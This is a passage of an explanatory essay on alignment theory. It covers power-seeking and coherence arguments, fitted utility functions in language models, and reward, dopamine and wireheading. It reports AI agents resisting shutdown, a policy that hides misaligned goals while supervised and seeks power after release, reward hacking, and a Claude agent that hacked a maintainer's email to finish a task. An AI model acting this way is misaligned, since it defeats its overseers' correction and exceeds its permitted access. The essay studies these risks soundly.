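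### How much of the conclusion survives?

The 2021 theorem is still an answer to sceptics who said that only a machine with human instincts would resist shutdown. An agent that plans to maximise some reward over states of the world would resist shutdown, even without a fear of death, if it could achieve its goal better while running. But the theorem doesn't show that a trained system will probably be like this, since neither it nor its successors give a probability that training will produce such an agent.

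The case for expecting power-seeking never depended entirely on these theorems. Joe Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) gives an informal argument with six premises. Two of them are that people will have strong incentives to build capable agents, and that aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy. None of the six requires counting reward functions, though each can be disputed.

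*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo and others, 2022) argues that very capable policies will probably learn some broad goals during training that conflict with people's. Such a policy would behave well as long as it expected supervisors to penalise bad behaviour, and the high reward it earned would reinforce the goals behind its good behaviour. After release, it would seek power more openly. Researchers can look for evidence of each step in trained models, but no experiment on a trained model could change how many rows in the table favour staying on.

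Turner's 2024 essay also leaves room for concern, because it excludes systems that developers deliberately train to act autonomously. When a reader asked about training a capable AI for a very long time on varied tasks, rewarded by outcome, Turner agreed that this "could be a very bad idea" because it might well produce an agent with broad goals. Training models to carry out long projects is closer to that case than to the light fine-tuning of chatbots that the essay defends.

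## Does having a utility function mean having a goal?

The theorems about power-seeking assume that an agent already has a goal and show what would help it achieve that goal. An older argument is meant to show that a competent agent must have a goal in the first place. A capable agent won't make choices that leave it worse off by its own standards, so its preferences must be coherent. An agent with coherent preferences acts as if it maximised expected utility. It therefore has a goal, and if it is capable enough, it will pursue that goal relentlessly, even when people try to stop it.

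By the last step, the meaning of "utility" has changed from a description of the agent's choices to something the agent is trying to achieve. The change is easy to miss because the last step looks like a restatement of the one before it.

### Paying to go round in circles

The case for coherence relies on money pumps, which are sequences of trades that leave someone with what they started with and less money. Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) describes someone who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion, and who will pay a cent for each improvement. Starting with a mushroom slice, they pay to switch to pineapple, then to onion, then back to mushroom. They now have the original slice and three cents less, and after a hundred rounds they have lost \$3. Steve Omohundro made the same point about someone with circular preferences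 among three cities, who would waste a lot of time on taxi rides. He also argued, in *The Basic AI Drives*, that AI systems would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources.

Yudkowsky calls this a dominated strategy, because another available strategy (keeping the first slice) does strictly better. Trading at inconsistent rates causes similar losses. In another example from the essay, Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades all 8 apples for 2 oranges, then trades one orange for 2 apples and another for 3. She ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange, having lost 3 apples by buying oranges at 4 apples each and selling them for less. To be sure of avoiding such losses, she has to trade as though each fruit had a consistent value, and these values are her utilities.

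This doesn't show that Alice has any such numbers in mind. The essay also describes Robert, a hospital administrator who wants to save as many lives as possible on a fixed budget and doesn't care about money. If he succeeds, his choices will roughly fit some price per life. Suppose he accepts every option that costs less than \$500,000 per life and rejects every option that costs more than \$600,000, and no option falls in between. Then \$510,000 and \$590,000 describe his choices equally well, and he may never have thought of a price. Yudkowsky says that none of this proves there is a separate thing called utility that Robert should pursue. The example assumes from the start that Robert's goal is to save lives.

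Yudkowsky also accepts that perfect coherence usually requires too much computation. But people probably couldn't spot the remaining mistakes of a much more intelligent machine, so it would look coherent to us.

### A robot that only twitches

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that every possible behaviour maximises some utility function. Take a robot whose wiring makes it twitch at every step, whatever happens. Let $h$ be a complete history of what the robot observes and does, and define

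$$U(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the robot twitches at every step of } h \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The robot is certain to get a utility of 1, the highest possible, so it maximises expected utility. We can define such a utility function for any system by giving 1 to the histories it would produce and 0 to all others. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* accepts that coherence is therefore consistent with any behaviour.

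The construction even works for the person with the pizza. If we assign a utility of 1 to the history in which they pay three cents to trade their way back to the slice they started with, they have done as well as possible. To call the trades a loss, we have to assume that they care about the slice and the money they end up with, and not about the trading.

So the argument uses "utility" in two senses. The claim that every capable agent has a utility function requires only a representation of the agent's choices, which can assign numbers to whole histories in any way that fits those choices, but the claim that the agent will pursue its goal relentlessly requires an aim, usually about the state of the world. Economists who treated a representation of preferences as a measure of wellbeing made a similar mistake.

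This difference means we should not expect the robot to act like a planner whose goal is to twitch as many times as possible.

| Situation | Robot with fixed wiring | Planner that wants many twitches |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody interferes | Twitches | Twitches |
| Someone reaches for the plug | Twitches until the power goes off | Tries to keep the power on |

As long as nobody interferes, the utility function "the number of twitches" fits the behavior of both machines. But the wired robot won't defend its power supply, because nothing in it works out how to get more twitches. Someone who watched it only while nobody interfered, and mistook the fitted function for an aim, would wrongly predict that it would defend its power supply.

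Shah's construction also weakens the claim that any slightly wrong utility function leads to catastrophe. Suppose a function assigns 1 to the histories a designer approves of and 0 to the rest, but by mistake assigns 1 to a history in which the designer stubs a toe. The worst result of this error is a minor injury. A small error is much more dangerous in a function that specifies what a capable planner should bring about.

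Omohundro and Yudkowsky may not have made the mistake themselves. Omohundro assumes that an AI system has goals and derives utility maximisation from that. One reviewer of Shah's essay thought that Yudkowsky, too, had claimed only that an agent with goals should maximise expected utility. Shah answered that readers, himself included, had come away with the stronger claim, whatever the texts were meant to say.

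### What if utility has to be about outcomes?

One natural reply is that Shah's function is contrived, and that we should count only simple functions of how the world turns out, such as the number of clean rooms in a building. Constant twitching doesn't maximise that number. We can also predict some of what a robot that maximises it will do. It will use the back door if the front door is locked, and it has a reason to avoid being switched off while some rooms are dirty. The usual argument for instrumental convergence therefore applies again.

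A utility function needs more than simplicity to count as a goal, since "twitch at every step" is about as simple as a rule can be. It also has to concern outcomes in the world at large, not just outcomes on a game board like AlphaZero's.

The restriction makes the argument work, but it doesn't follow from money pumps. It is an extra premise about what the system cares about and needs its own support. Shah agrees that such support may exist, for instance because people will want to build systems that achieve things. A commenter who defended the original argument replied that reinforcement learning usually grades later outcomes, so a system that wasted its effort going in circles would score badly and training would remove the habit. This is a good reason to expect less circling. But a system can also score well on outcomes through a patchwork of habits, as the trash robot did, so we still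 need to know what training on reward produces.

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, treats coherence as a pressure toward goal-directed behavior, not proof of it. A system with several conflicting aims would generally achieve more of them if it resolved the conflicts, so it has some reason to become more consistent and single-minded. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* also says Shah's argument is technically sound but misses an important connection between coherence and goals. The pressure seems real, but it can act only on a system that already has aims. As AI Impacts notes, coherence arguments apply only to creatures with preferences, and it is hard to see what the twitching robot would prefer.

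### Are there any coherence theorems?

The philosopher Elliott Thornley disputes an earlier step. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), written as EJT, he says that AI safety researchers often cite theorems that supposedly show an agent is liable to follow dominated strategies unless we can represent it as maximising expected utility. He argues that no such theorems exist. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, for example, proves that a utility function exists for preferences that satisfy certain axioms, but it doesn't mention dominated strategies. Someone still has to show that an agent that breaks an axiom will lose out.

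An agent with circular preferences can be led through a series of trades that lose it money, which is called a money pump. It is harder to make this argument for completeness, the axiom that an agent can compare any two options. Suppose Maya can't compare being a nurse with being a violinist, and an extra \$1,000 for the nursing job doesn't change that. She has the better-paid nursing job, swaps it for the violinist's job, and then swaps that for the same nursing job without the extra \$1,000. She had no preference against either swap, but she has lost \$1,000. She can prevent this by never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. Under that rule, she stays a violinist after the first swap. Nobody can pump money out of her this way, but her preferences are still incomplete, so no utility function over the jobs represents them.

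Some replies dispute the wording. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *There are no coherence theorems* called the title wrong, because the theorems Thornley discusses are real and concern agents with a certain kind of coherence. The commenter also said Thornley would need a stronger case against completeness and against other possible ways to exploit such agents. Another reader pointed out that Yudkowsky's own definition is looser: if an agent isn't harming itself in some particular way, we can view it as having some matching coherence property. The example of Alice's fruit fits that definition.

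Arbital's *Coherence theorems* does make the claim Thornley criticises. It says that, broadly speaking, an agent must be executing dominated strategies if its behaviour fits no consistent preference ordering. Maya is a counterexample if the ordering has to be a complete ranking of jobs. A defender could answer that her choices do fit a ranking of whole histories, in which it is bad to take a job worse than one she gave up. But any behaviour fits some ranking of whole histories, so this defence would keep the claim true but leave it with little content.

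### Utilities fitted to language models' choices

Researchers have also measured utility functions in real systems. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote a list of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, global poverty falling by 10% and an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed each language model two outcomes at a time and asked which state of the world it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked each question in both orders, usually ten times. The main text reports on 23 models, from small open ones to GPT-4o, and an appendix lists 33.

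They then looked for numbers that would reproduce the choices. In their model, each outcome's utility varies from one occasion to the next around a mean. Let $d$ be the mean for $x$ minus the mean for $y$, and let $s^2$ be the sum of the two variances. The language model then chooses $x$ with probability

$$\Phi(d/s)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This resembles how developers fit reward models, except that the language model, not human raters, makes the choices.

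The fit improved as models became more capable. If a model's preferences were random, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a circle like the pizza toppings, but for the largest models fewer than 1% did. Larger models' utilities for gambles were also closer to the probability-weighted average of their utilities for the outcomes. Simple probes trained to predict the utilities from a network's internal activity worked better on larger models.

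The results that attracted most attention were exchange rates. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve to the utility of $N$ units of each good $X$, such as lives saved in a particular country:

$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X$$

Setting two curves equal shows how much of one good is worth a given amount of another. If two countries' curves both have a slope of 1 and the first country's $b$ is higher by 2.3, then one life in the first country is worth $e^{2.3}$, or about 10, in the second. For GPT-4o, one life in Japan was worth roughly ten in the United States, and one atheist's life roughly ten Christians'. The model's choices also put its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Other results were more reassuring. For instance, outcomes that gave an AI coercive power tended to score lower in larger models.

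### Do the choices survive rewording?

Mazeika and colleagues tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini with translations into six other languages, typing errors, different phrasings, different labels for the options and long stretches of unrelated code in the prompt. The utilities stayed highly correlated, but a high correlation across a varied list is weak evidence that preferences between closely ranked outcomes stayed the same. Suppose four outcomes have utilities of 3, 0.1, 0 and −3. If we swap the middle two utilities, the correlation between the old and new numbers is still above 0.999, even though one preference has reversed.

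Models also have to choose an outcome when they are indifferent. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o then tended to pick "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B", whichever outcome came first. They average over both orders, which turns this habit into a 50–50 split. When Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave GPT-4o a neutral option, it valued lives from different countries equally. This result is a serious problem for the headline exchange rates, but indifference doesn't fully explain them. A model that valued all lives equally might favour Japan to break a tie, but it should still save nine Americans over one Japanese person. Either GPT-4o has a preference that it conceals when it can answer neutrally, or its forced choices depend more on the names of the countries than on the number of lives.

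Other tests give mixed results. Khan and colleagues asked five leading models 180 survey questions and found that reversing the answer options, or asking for a number instead of words, often shifted the models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, which had seemed reluctant to sacrifice one person to save several, gave the utilitarian answer 99–100% of the time after the researchers reworded the question. By contrast, *EconEvals* (2025) measured how patient six models were in financial choices and found that the choice of model explained 97.9% of the variation, while 36 versions of the prompt made no significant difference. But those versions changed only people's names, which is much milder than adding a neutral option.

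### Do models work for what they prefer?

A model could make perfectly stable choices and still do nothing to bring about the outcomes it ranks highly. Mazeika and colleagues offer some evidence that models do act to bring them about. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. But naming a painting is still answering a question about preferences, so this result shows that two kinds of answer are consistent, not that the models work towards a goal.

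Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested directly whether models put more effort into work that would bring about outcomes they prefer. They first fitted utilities to the choices of seven models and correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices they had held back. Then they asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, translations and reports on technical failures for an imaginary competition. They told the model that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, either high or low in that model's own ranking. Three other language models compared the entries without seeing this promise. The researchers ran similar comparisons with other changes to the prompt.

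| Change to the prompt | Compared with | Share of decided comparisons won | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-utility outcome for winning | Low-utility outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Instruction to make a strong effort | No such instruction | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer | "You are a skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome for winning | No outcome mentioned | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

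The models could write better essays when told to, but they didn't do so when better essays would lead to outcomes they preferred. Larger differences in utility didn't help, and neither did letting the models reason before writing. They wrote no better when they could save 1,000 lives than in a competition with nothing at stake.

The models could have goals and still behave this way. A model may not believe in the sponsor, or may think that a good assistant should do equally good work whatever the prize. The last row shows that a sufficiently harmful outcome can affect a model's work, although the researchers chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid. The researchers didn't test the most capable models.

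Zhou and Ackerman conclude that preferences that look misaligned are not necessarily a safety concern. They are right insofar as a model with a strange ranking is not necessarily trying to bring about whatever it ranks highest. But the ranking can still do harm if the system's job is to choose. Zhou and Ackerman report that another 2026 study, by Slama and colleagues, found that models' preferences predicted their advice about donations, while the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. If a hospital let a model decide which patients to treat first, a stable bias in its choices would affect patients directly, even if the model never did anything to promote that bias elsewhere.

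## Is a value function the same thing as a person's values?

Researchers often describe the rankings they fit to a language model's choices as the model's values. In reinforcement learning, though, a value is a forecast of return. In ordinary speech, a person's values are what they care about. Philosophers also use "value" for what is good, whether or not anyone cares about it.

Suppose a runner with an injured knee passes a bakery two weeks before a marathon. Based on past experience, her brain may predict that buying a doughnut will bring the most reward. She cares about the marathon, so she plans to train instead, but resting would be best for her. We could say she "values" the doughnut, the training or her health, and mean something different each time.

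Even "what a person cares about" is ambiguous. Butlin, in *AI Alignment and Human Reward* (2021), lists several ways people treat things as valuable, including choosing them, desiring them, believing they are good, and tending to take pleasure in them. An AI system could learn different "human values" depending on which of these it learned from. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) calls the term notoriously imprecise, and says that researchers often equate values with preferences without saying so, "in the guise of 'reward' or 'utility'".

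### Loopholes and emotions

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) describes reward hacking as exploiting loopholes "in the value function". In standard terminology, the loopholes are in the reward function. In the boat race, a value function that forecast a high score for circling would have been correct. Improving the forecast would only have helped the boat circle, so the designers needed to change how the race awarded points. An error in the value function can also mislead an agent, but then the agent gets less reward than it forecast.

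Heylighen seems to use "value function" for any formula that scores outcomes, but the paper's main point about such formulas is still right. People and machines that maximise a proxy can neglect what it was meant to measure, as teachers do when they teach to the test.

Another change of meaning in the same paper does affect its conclusion. Heylighen first defines values as "systematic preferences", but later says that AI systems have no inherent values, only preferences that they have acquired, because they don't have to keep themselves alive. The paper concludes that we needn't worry about AI systems wanting to dominate people. AI systems' not needing to survive is a reason to doubt that they have an inborn drive for status like that of social animals. But acquired preferences can be dangerous too, since the Claude agent that hacked a maintainer's email to complete a challenge didn't need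 a survival instinct to do so.

Patel's November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever* compares emotions to a value function more carefully. Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, describes a man who lost his emotions after brain damage. The man could still speak well and solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. Patel suggests that the man had lost something like a value function. Sutskever agrees that emotions should be "some kind of a value function thing", but says that machine learning has no great analogy for them.

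Sutskever then explains the technical term correctly. A chess player who loses a piece doesn't have to finish the game to know that something went wrong, and a value function gives a learning system the same kind of early warning. Dread or excitement may do this for people. But giving a system a value function wouldn't by itself give it human values, because a value function forecasts whatever the system's reward function rewards. Sutskever also says that anything developers can do with a value function they can do without one, only more slowly.

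### Dopamine as a prediction error

Temporal-difference learning is a family of algorithms that learn from such early warnings. After each step from state $s$ to state $s'$, the algorithm computes a prediction error and uses it to correct the forecast:

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s), \qquad V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,\delta$$

The error $\delta$ is positive when things turn out better than the forecast and negative when they turn out worse. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far each error moves the forecast. If the forecasts are already accurate, the average error after an action is the action's advantage.

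Suppose a monkey sees a light and then gets juice with a reward of 1. The light always comes as a surprise, so the forecast before it is 0. Let $\gamma$ be 1 and $\alpha$ be 0.5.

| Trial | Forecast when the light comes on | Error at the light | Error when the juice is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Third | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| After many trials | 1 | 1 | 0 |
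| After many trials, but no juice comes | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The error moves from the juice to the light, although the juice is as rewarding as before. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) connected this theory with recordings from neurons that release dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain. As *Dopamine, Prediction Error and Beyond* recounts, the neurons fired more when monkeys got unexpected juice. When a visual cue came before the juice, the neurons responded to the cue instead, and when expected juice didn't arrive, they fired less.

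Schultz (2010), in *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk*, reports that 75–80% of dopamine neurons in the midbrain respond within a tenth of a second to unexpected food or drink. Compared with a reward after 2 seconds, monkeys valued the same reward about 25% less after 4 seconds, 50% less after 8 and 75% less after 16, and the neurons' response to the cue that predicted the reward fell in a similar way.

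The neurons' responses don't match the formula perfectly. When a cue signalled two equally likely amounts of juice, the neurons responded the same way to the larger amount whether the two amounts were close together or far apart, even though the prediction error could be ten times as large when they were far apart. The neurons seem to adjust the error to the usual spread of rewards. A minority also respond to unpleasant events such as puffs of air.

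So the brief burst of dopamine that people call the brain's reward signal corresponds best to $\delta$, not to the reward $r$ or the value $V$. Neuroscientists also call the juice a reward, and in everyday speech the reward may be the pleasure of drinking it.

### Wanting and liking

In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, Robinson and Berridge (2024) say that experiments on rats changed their minds about dopamine being the chemical of pleasure, as popular writing often treats it. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes, much as human babies do. Rats that had lost 98–99% of the dopamine in two brain regions never ate or drank voluntarily, but they still licked their lips when researchers put a sweet solution in their mouths. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue food more without any sign that they enjoyed it more. Patients with Parkinson's disease, which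 depletes dopamine, gave milkshakes normal ratings even when they were apathetic about getting them.

Robinson and Berridge conclude that dopamine drives "wanting" but not liking. They put "wanting" in quotation marks because it can occur without any conscious desire. In one study, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. The users insisted that both were placebos, yet they pressed the cocaine button more often.

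"Wanting" also differs from what a person cares about, because someone can sincerely wish to quit a drug and still feel a strong urge to take it. Edmund Rolls's theory separates wanting and liking less sharply. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* sets out his view that genes specify certain rewards as goals, and that this specification explains both why an animal works for a reward and how it feels on getting it. This would explain why wanting and liking usually go together, but it doesn't imply that they always do.

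### If people don't pursue brain reward, will AI systems?

Turner uses people as evidence that systems trained on reward need not pursue it. In an example from *Reward is not the optimization target*, someone eats pizza with friends. The taste triggers reward in the brain, which reinforces the thoughts that led to it, such as the thought that the pizza shop is nearby. Few of those thoughts are about reward. Turner thinks people come to care about things like dogs in this way, and then avoid wireheading (stimulating their reward circuits directly) because it would turn them into people who no longer cared about dogs.

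Turner complicates this in a footnote to the essay, where he expects that most people would prefer the pleasure of pizza without the pizza to the pizza without the pleasure, unless they needed the calories. His definition of a reward optimiser relies on almost the same choice, with "reward" in place of "pleasure". So if pleasure were the brain's reward, most people would choose as reward optimisers do in this case. Turner doubts that pleasure and prediction error are the same, and the experiments on rats support him. But prediction error is an odd counterpart to an AI system's reward, since it disappears once the reward is expected.

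Christiano objected that a lot happens in human brains besides reinforcement learning, so the fact that people don't pursue reward isn't very informative. He doubted, for instance, that learning from reward could explain the details of people's fear of death or their hopes for their children.

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who models the brain as a reinforcement learning system, replied that an artificial agent's code also contains other things, such as a world model that learns by prediction, and we still call it a reinforcement learning agent. On his account, the brain's reward function covers things like hunger, sex and friendship, and it trains the value function that people use to make plans. Someone who foresees that a drug would change what they want can decide never to try it, so its reward never trains them. Byrnes claims only that such an agent won't *necessarily* try to maximise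 reward.

This explanation applies only to an agent that can predict how rewards will change it and doesn't already choose by predicted reward. Turner imagined an agent that has learned to like raspberries and avoids a blueberry worth 100 times the reward, because getting the blueberry would change the agent's tastes. A reader answered that EfficientZero, a program that plans with a learned model, would predict the higher reward and take the blueberry. Both could be right, because EfficientZero's designers built it to plan for reward, while Turner's agent plans for raspberries.

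Human rewards may also differ from the ones developers use. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes suggests that the brain's rewards for sociality, morality and self-image depend on what people are thinking as well as what they do. A typical reward model scores only a chatbot's output, so training with it might produce quite different motives.

If the brain learns at least partly from reward, people are a good counterexample to the claim that any system trained on reward must pursue it. They are much weaker evidence that language models won't pursue reward. For most of history nobody knew that brains had reward circuits, and even now hardly anyone can stimulate them directly, but a language model learns about graders from text before its reinforcement learning begins.

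Drugs give people cruder access, and according to Robinson and Berridge, 25–40% of those who try heroin become addicted. But addiction doesn't clearly show that people pursue reward either. The cocaine users in the button study chose the drug without knowing it, so their behaviour changed even though they weren't trying to get a reward.

*Evidentialism about Reward* (De Font-Reaulx, 2026) explains differently why people can resist wireheading. It treats reward signals as evidence about what is worth pursuing, much as signals from the eye are evidence about distance. Someone who wants a doughnut and then reads that it has 600 calories may want it less, without any new reward. A faked reward is like an optical illusion, which we can discount once we know its source. De Font-Reaulx infers that a rational agent that treats reward as evidence wouldn't wirehead. This is plausible, but we would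 still need to show that training produces such an agent. As Cohen and colleagues pointed out, an agent could instead conclude that the signal itself is what matters.

### Should AI systems learn our reward functions?

Even if people don't pursue their brain's reward, Butlin asks whether an AI system could use it as a guide to what is good for them. He defines a person's reward function as their innate tendency to treat stimuli such as food, social contact and injury as good or bad when learning. This function doesn't include ice cream or particular friends, because people have to learn to value those.

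Butlin's test is whether a high-reward life would be good for the person living it. Such a life might be fairly good, with plenty of food, good relationships and little physical suffering. If making progress in learning is also rewarding, as some psychologists think, the life would include knowledge and new abilities.

But Butlin also sees reasons for pessimism. If reward is a signal inside the brain, electrical stimulation could produce a high-reward life with none of these things. The brain may also have several learning systems with different reward functions, in which case no single function would be the right one to learn. Or it may have no reward function, if reinforcement learning is a poor model of how people choose.

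### Is negative reward painful?

People sometimes worry that a system suffers when it gets negative rewards. Suppose a system works on a task that never ends, its rewards range from −9 to −1, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. If we add 10 to every reward, they range from 1 to 9, and every return rises by the same amount:

$$10 + 0.9 \times 10 + 0.9^2 \times 10 + \dots = \frac{10}{1 - 0.9} = 100$$

The best policy is therefore the same. The advantages are also unchanged, so a policy gradient that used exact advantages would make the same updates and produce the same network. If negative reward were pain and positive reward were pleasure, a programmer could turn a life of suffering into a life of pleasure by changing a constant that makes no difference to the trained system. So the sign of the reward alone can't show that a system is suffering.

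This argument fails if the system can end the task, because adding a constant can then make staying better than leaving, as with the robot at the door. If leaving gives 0, the sign of the reward for each further step shows whether staying is better or worse than leaving. An animal's attempt to escape can be a sign of pain, but we wouldn't conclude that a robot was in pain because it followed a fixed rule to leave every room.

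We also have no reason to think that a reward of 0 marks the natural zero on Kahneman and colleagues' scale for experience.

Researchers who study animal and AI welfare look for other evidence. They ask, for example, whether a system processes information in the ways that theories of consciousness require, or whether it will give up something it wants in order to avoid a harmful stimulus, as animals in pain do. Behaviour is harder to interpret in language models than in rats. As Heylighen notes, a chatbot has learned from human conversations how an empathic, feeling person would respond, so it can sound as if it has feelings whether or not it does.

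Heylighen proposes the stricter condition that a system can have good or bad feelings only if events can help or threaten its continued existence, as they do for a living body. Current language models don't maintain themselves, so on this view they can't suffer, whatever rewards they get in training. This view may explain why feelings evolved in animals, but it doesn't show that a system without a body to protect could never have them.
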